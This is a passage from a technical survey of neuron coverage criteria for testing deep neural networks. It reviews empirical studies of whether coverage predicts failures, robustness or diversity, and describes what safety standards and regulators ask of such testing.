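The example network is small enough to compare the two degrees by hand. Each mutant lowers one of the nine weights between layers 2 and 3 by 1, and a test kills the mutant if any value of layer 3 after activation changes. The five inputs x1 to x5 form ten suites of two tests each, so suite size is fixed.

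| Neuron coverage | Suites | Mutants killed, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4/6 | {x2, x5} | 4 |
| 5/6 | {x3, x4}, {x2, x3}, {x1, x4}, {x3, x5} | 2, 4, 5, 5 |
| 6/6 | {x2, x4}, {x1, x3}, {x4, x5}, {x1, x2}, {x1, x5} | 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 |

Most studies summarise such data with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank all suites in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. In this example it is 0.56, so the strong coverage hypothesis holds. The hypothesis allows exceptions, such as {x2, x5}, which has the lowest coverage but kills twice as many mutants as {x3, x4}.

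The correlation comes largely from the kind of fault used. Lowering a weight changes the output only if the neurons at both ends of the connection are active on the same test, so suites that activate more neurons have more chances to kill a mutant. Such mutants resemble errors in copying a network. A network trained on faulty data, such as the digit classifier that Pei and colleagues trained on mislabelled nines, is a better model of errors in what a network has learned. However, training involves random choices, so two networks trained on the same correct data also disagree on some inputs. One different output is therefore not enough to kill a mutant, and the tester has to compare several networks trained on the correct data with several trained on the faulty data.

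### Neuron coverage as a goal for generating tests

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of generating inputs to increase neuron coverage. To two standard methods for producing adversarial examples, CW and PGD, they added a term that rewards spreading activity evenly over the neurons of a layer. By varying the weight of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 suites of 100 images each. They used eight networks, ranging from a digit classifier with 478 neurons to an image classifier with 563,210, and including two that steer cars.

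For each combination of network, attack method and activation threshold, the study computed the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of images that fooled the network. Only two of the 64 combinations had a strong positive correlation (0.7 or more), and 33 had a negative one. The study reports no value for eight combinations.

Both strong correlations came from the same digit classifier with ten hidden layers under the CW attack. The correlation was 0.76 with a threshold of 0.2 and −0.67 with a threshold of 0. Changing the threshold alone can therefore determine whether higher coverage seems to help or harm.

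They also estimated how natural the generated images looked, using two scores from research on image generators. Only 1 of 64 correlations strongly supported the idea that higher coverage goes with more natural images, while 44 went against it. Finally, they measured *output impartiality*, which is how evenly a suite's predicted labels are spread over the classes. Of its 64 correlations with coverage, 3 were strongly positive and 21 negative.

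These results concern coverage as a goal for a search more than coverage as a measure of an existing suite. Both the added term and the attack influence how each image is changed, so giving more weight to one leaves less for the other. The average success rate was 65% without the term and fell steadily to 35% as the term's weight rose. Suites with higher coverage may therefore have had fewer failures because the generator was optimised less for causing them. Harel-Canada and colleagues similarly warn against maximising neuron coverage when generating tests, but do not call it useless.

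Pei and colleagues' generator likewise found fewer disagreements when it pursued the coverage goal than when it did not. According to Byun and colleagues, Li and colleagues argued in 2019 that the success of coverage-guided adversarial testing did not come from the strength of the coverage criterion. A generator that searches for adversarial examples will find some whether or not it measures coverage.

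Sekhon and Fleming observed that new corner-case behaviour still appeared after neuron coverage had reached 100%, so full neuron coverage does not mean that a search has found everything. Once coverage is full, the criterion can no longer guide a search, because further tests cannot increase the coverage degree.

### Suites of equal size

Chen and colleagues tested the strong coverage hypothesis more directly, using nine pairs of networks and datasets that covered digits, photographs, steering and spoken words. For each pair and each method of making adversarial examples, they drew 500 suites at each of three sizes (100, 500 and 1,000 inputs). Every suite mixed ordinary and adversarial inputs in a random proportion. They then correlated the suites' coverage with their share of adversarial inputs. Suite size made little difference to the results.

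The table gives some correlations for suites of 1,000 inputs. The adversarial inputs come from the C&W method, except for speech, which needs its own method.

| Network and data | Neuron coverage | 1,000 sections | Strong activation | Surprise (likelihood-based) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | −0.10 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | −0.26 | −0.49 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 0.06 | −0.24 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
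| ResNet-50, ImageNet | −0.26 | 0.24 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| DeepSpeech, spoken words | −0.79 | −0.51 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

Across the 29 combinations of network and attack, multisection coverage had a moderate or stronger positive correlation (0.4 or more) in only one and a negative correlation in 13. Strong activation coverage did best among the five structural criteria, with five moderate or stronger positive correlations and three negative ones. The proposed explanation is that adversarial inputs mostly produce neuron values in the same regions as ordinary inputs, so criteria that record those regions cannot distinguish the two kinds of input.

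Surprise coverage, which compares a network's behaviour on a test with its behaviour on the training data, did better. Its likelihood-based version had at least a moderate correlation for five of the nine pairs. But it failed on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where there are many classes and the networks are less accurate. The score depends on the predicted class, so it compares a misclassified image with the training data of the wrong class.

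Chen and colleagues also drew suites with only ordinary inputs and compared coverage with the share of misclassified inputs. Of 61 correlations, 45 were not significant, 3 were negative and 13 were weakly positive. None was moderate or stronger. They point out that many of their networks make few errors on ordinary inputs, so the share of errors varies little between suites. LeNet-5 is 98.68% accurate, so it misclassifies about 13 digits in a suite of 1,000 on average. This explanation is less convincing for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, which misclassifies about 286 out of 1,000 images. For that network, the share of errors had a correlation of −0.01 with neuron coverage and −0.17 with multisection coverage.

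The study leaves sign-sign coverage and related criteria out of the main experiments because they take too long to compute. Its results for structural coverage therefore apply mainly to criteria defined on single neurons.

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, counted the causes of failures instead of individual failures. They clustered misclassified images by visual features and by how the network misclassified them, and treated each cluster as one fault. A suite detects a fault if it contains at least one image from that cluster.

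To check that the clusters correspond to causes of misclassification, they took each of the ten largest clusters for two networks, retrained the network on 85% of the cluster's images and tested it on the remaining 15%. The original networks had misclassified all of these images. After retraining, the first network correctly classified 67% of the held-out images from the same cluster and 28% of the images from other clusters. The second correctly classified 69% and 30%. Images in a cluster therefore mostly share a cause, but the improvement on other clusters shows that the causes are not fully separate.

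One study compared coverage with the number of faults for 60 random suites at each of five sizes between 100 and 1,000. It concluded that the two are not correlated, though it is more exact to say that the correlations are weak and unstable. On the digit classifier LeNet-1, boundary coverage had a correlation of −0.30 for suites of 100 images and 0.32 for suites of 200. On LeNet-5, neuron coverage had significant correlations of 0.29 and 0.27 at the two largest sizes but not at the smaller ones. Seven criteria and five sizes give 35 correlations for each network, so some are likely to be significant by chance.

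Byun and colleagues studied a more practical situation, in which a tester uses coverage to choose inputs from a large pool. They trained three kinds of network on each of three tasks: digits, CIFAR-10 images and steering. For digits and CIFAR-10, the pools held about 90,000 images, including versions with noise and other corruptions. For each criterion, they went through the pool in the same random order and kept an input only if it increased coverage, up to a limit of 10,000.

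The table shows the failures found, as a percentage of 10,000. *Manifold coverage*, the paper's own criterion, counts the cells that the tests reach in an autoencoder's latent space. The autoencoder represents each image as seven numbers, and the cells come from dividing the range of each number into five or six sections. The last column is for *prioritisation*, which ignores coverage and selects the inputs on which the network is least certain.

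| Network and task | Random | Surprise (distance-based) | Manifold (6 sections) | Boundary | Prioritisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, digits | 11.0 | 20.7 | 7.1 | 1.4 | 41.0 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 0.5 | 24.5 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 | 17.8 | 11.6 | 3.9 | 43.3 |
| Network-in-Network, steering | 17.4 | – | 65.0 | 35.4 | 78.3 |
| ResNet-32, steering | 17.1 | – | 40.0 | 15.5 | 55.7 |

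Low percentages can be misleading because some criteria ran out of inputs that could increase coverage long before the limit, and could no longer guide selection. For example, the figures for neuron coverage on LeNet's digits are between 0.1% and 0.5%, even though the first inputs it selected were unusually likely to fail. Each percentage is apparently the number of failures divided by the full budget of 10,000 inputs, not by the smaller number selected.

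No criterion was consistently better than random selection. Distance-based surprise coverage nearly doubled the failures for LeNet on digits but made no difference for LeNet on CIFAR-10. Manifold coverage was worse than random selection on digits but was the best criterion on steering. The steering pool came from a different environment than the training data, which gave an advantage to criteria that reward novelty. Byun and colleagues conclude that how effective coverage is depends heavily on the dataset, the network and the criterion's settings.

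Prioritisation found far more failures than any criterion in the table. For classifiers, it ranks inputs by the entropy of the predicted probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_C$ for the C classes:

$$-\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c$$

With two classes, the probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06, so the tester would check the input with the higher entropy first. But this method only ranks the inputs in a pool and does not measure how thorough a suite is. It also tends to select many failures with the same cause. For the Network-in-Network model on the steering task, prioritisation raised the failures from 17.4% to 78.3%, but retraining on a sample chosen this way left an average error of 0.041, slightly worse than the 0.039 for a random sample.

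The evidence for programs is not much better. Byun and colleagues report that earlier studies found only weak support for the strong coverage hypothesis on real programs. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite a study by Inozemtseva and a co-author which found that code coverage is not strongly correlated with detecting defects. Part of the problem with coverage for networks may therefore lie in the idea of coverage itself.

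### Coverage and robustness

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) measured the coverage of many networks on the original test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared it with the networks' robustness. Neuron coverage had a correlation of between −0.16 and −0.29 with the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an input must change before its predicted label can change. Networks with higher neuron coverage were therefore, if anything, slightly less robust by this measure. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the networks' Lipschitz constants, and on MNIST none of the other coverage criteria correlated with any robustness measure.

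This is weak evidence against the strong coverage hypothesis, because the networks differ but the tests don't. Two networks can compute the same function, and so be equally robust, while the same suite has different coverage on them, as in the examples of splitting and rescaling a neuron. Even if coverage perfectly predicted failures among the suites for one network, it might not predict robustness across networks. The result is still a reason not to treat a network's coverage as evidence that it is safe.

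The same study found that the criteria generally correlate with one another, except for boundary coverage. High coverage on several structural criteria is therefore not independent evidence that a test suite is good, since the criteria may share the same weaknesses.

### Whether better criteria would help

One objection to these studies is that they tested poor criteria. The results for surprise coverage partly support this, but they depend on a parameter that the tester has to guess. Chen and colleagues first set the upper bound U on surprise to the highest score of any test input. When they lowered U so that the most surprising tenth of the inputs exceeded it, the correlation for likelihood-based surprise on ResNet-20 fell from 0.68 to −0.86. This is probably because many adversarial inputs now exceeded U and no longer counted, so suites with more of them covered fewer intervals.

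*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports better results for *critical pathways*, sets of neurons that matter for a decision. In every network it tested, suites that covered more of these pathways had a significantly higher share of failed tests. However, the tests were synthetic, and the method is meant to locate the neurons responsible for failures. If it selects pathways for their part in earlier failures, tests that activate them would be expected to fail more often. The result supports looking for failures near known ones, but it is weaker evidence that covering pathways chosen without knowledge of earlier failures would reveal new failures.

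Newer criteria also need independent checks. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews neural coverage, the score based on how neurons vary together, and includes its own empirical validation with public code and data. Before this review, most of the evidence for a new criterion typically came from the paper that proposed it.

For language models, memory and computation requirements already limit which criteria researchers can compare. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* lists these requirements for each criterion and evaluates only the feasible and representative ones. According to Byun and colleagues, storing one bit for each of 100 million units takes about 12 megabytes per test, and multisection coverage multiplies this by the number of sections.

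### Whether coverage measures diversity

A second reply is that coverage shows how varied a suite is, and varied suites are worth having even if they do not reveal more failures. This fits the finding by Pei and colleagues that digits from different classes share fewer active neurons than digits from the same class. But later comparisons found little support for a link between coverage and variety. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* reports that many structural criteria are insensitive both to functional diversity and to a suite's ability to detect defects. Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and the diversity of a suite's images.

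They propose to measure diversity directly. A separate network, trained on a large collection of photographs, turns each image into a list of features. If V is the matrix with one row of features per image, the *geometric diversity* of the suite is

$$G = \det(V V^{T})$$

which is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For example, the feature lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a square of area 1, so G = 1. The lists (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) point in almost the same direction and span a thin parallelogram of area 0.1, so G = 0.01. Two identical lists give 0.

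In a test of the measure, geometric diversity rose each time some images in a set of 100 were replaced so that the set contained more classes. It also correlated with the number of faults more reliably than coverage did. On a 12-layer network for CIFAR-10, its correlations were between 0.25 and 0.32 for all five suite sizes, while those for neuron coverage ranged from −0.22 to 0.22, none of which was significant.

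These correlations are stable but weak by the standard of Chen and colleagues, who call anything below 0.4 weak, so even geometric diversity would not satisfy the strong coverage hypothesis. Geometric diversity also has no list of objectives and no value for full coverage. Its score is 0 if the suite contains even one duplicate image or has more images than features. Its main practical advantage is that a tester can compute it without access to the network under test.

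### Whether coverage exposes untested behaviour

The third reply is only that a low coverage degree is informative, even if a high one doesn't indicate a good test suite, because the unmet objectives show what the tests have missed. Testers of avionics software use coverage this way. This use requires objectives that a tester can interpret.

Byun and colleagues illustrate this with manifold coverage. They left all 2s and 6s out of a small suite of handwritten digits, described each digit by two numbers, and divided the range of each number into ten sections. The suite covered 34 of the 100 combinations of sections. When they decoded uncovered combinations into images, some were 2s and 6s, and another was a 0 in a style that the suite lacked. A tester who saw these images would know what to add to the suite.

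With neuron coverage, it is less clear which pictures to add, because it is often impossible to tell from an uncovered neuron what kind of picture is missing. Neuron coverage might well have been 100% in the same experiment, since a few digits can activate every neuron of a small classifier.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that neurons represent what the network learned from its training data, so high neuron coverage shows at most that the tests exercise those learned features. If the training data contained no snow-covered signs, the network may have no neurons that respond specifically to snow. A test set without snow could then reach full coverage, and the coverage degree would not reveal the gap that the tester needs to find. The paper concludes that better neuron criteria would not necessarily give better safety guarantees.

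This objection applies to manifold coverage when the autoencoder learns from the same data as the network, since both may be unable to represent snow. It does not apply in the same way to objectives that experts derive from operating conditions, because experts can list snow even if the training data contains none.

### What standards and regulators ask

Standards bodies describe the criteria but do not require them. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 technical report on testing AI-based systems, describes neuron coverage, a version of it with a threshold, and sign-sign coverage, among others. ISO technical reports contain no requirements, so the document sets no required coverage percentage. The 2021 syllabus for the AI testing certificate of the ISTQB, an international body that certifies software testers, covers similar measures. It states that there is little objective evidence that they are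 effective, and that the same is true of statement coverage, which safety standards nevertheless require.

The aviation software standard DO-178C sets coverage objectives for code, so a developer could meet its statement coverage objective while testing hardly any of the network's learned behaviour. The European aviation regulator therefore puts more weight on data in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. It asks developers to define the system's operating conditions and to show that the data are complete and representative for those conditions. This is closer to coverage of the input space than to coverage of neurons.

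The automotive standard ISO 26262 also recommends statement, branch and MC/DC coverage of code, depending on how serious the hazard is. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends automotive safety guidance to AI and relies on a reasoned safety case supported by several kinds of evidence. None of these documents requires tests to cover a minimum percentage of neurons or neuron pairs.
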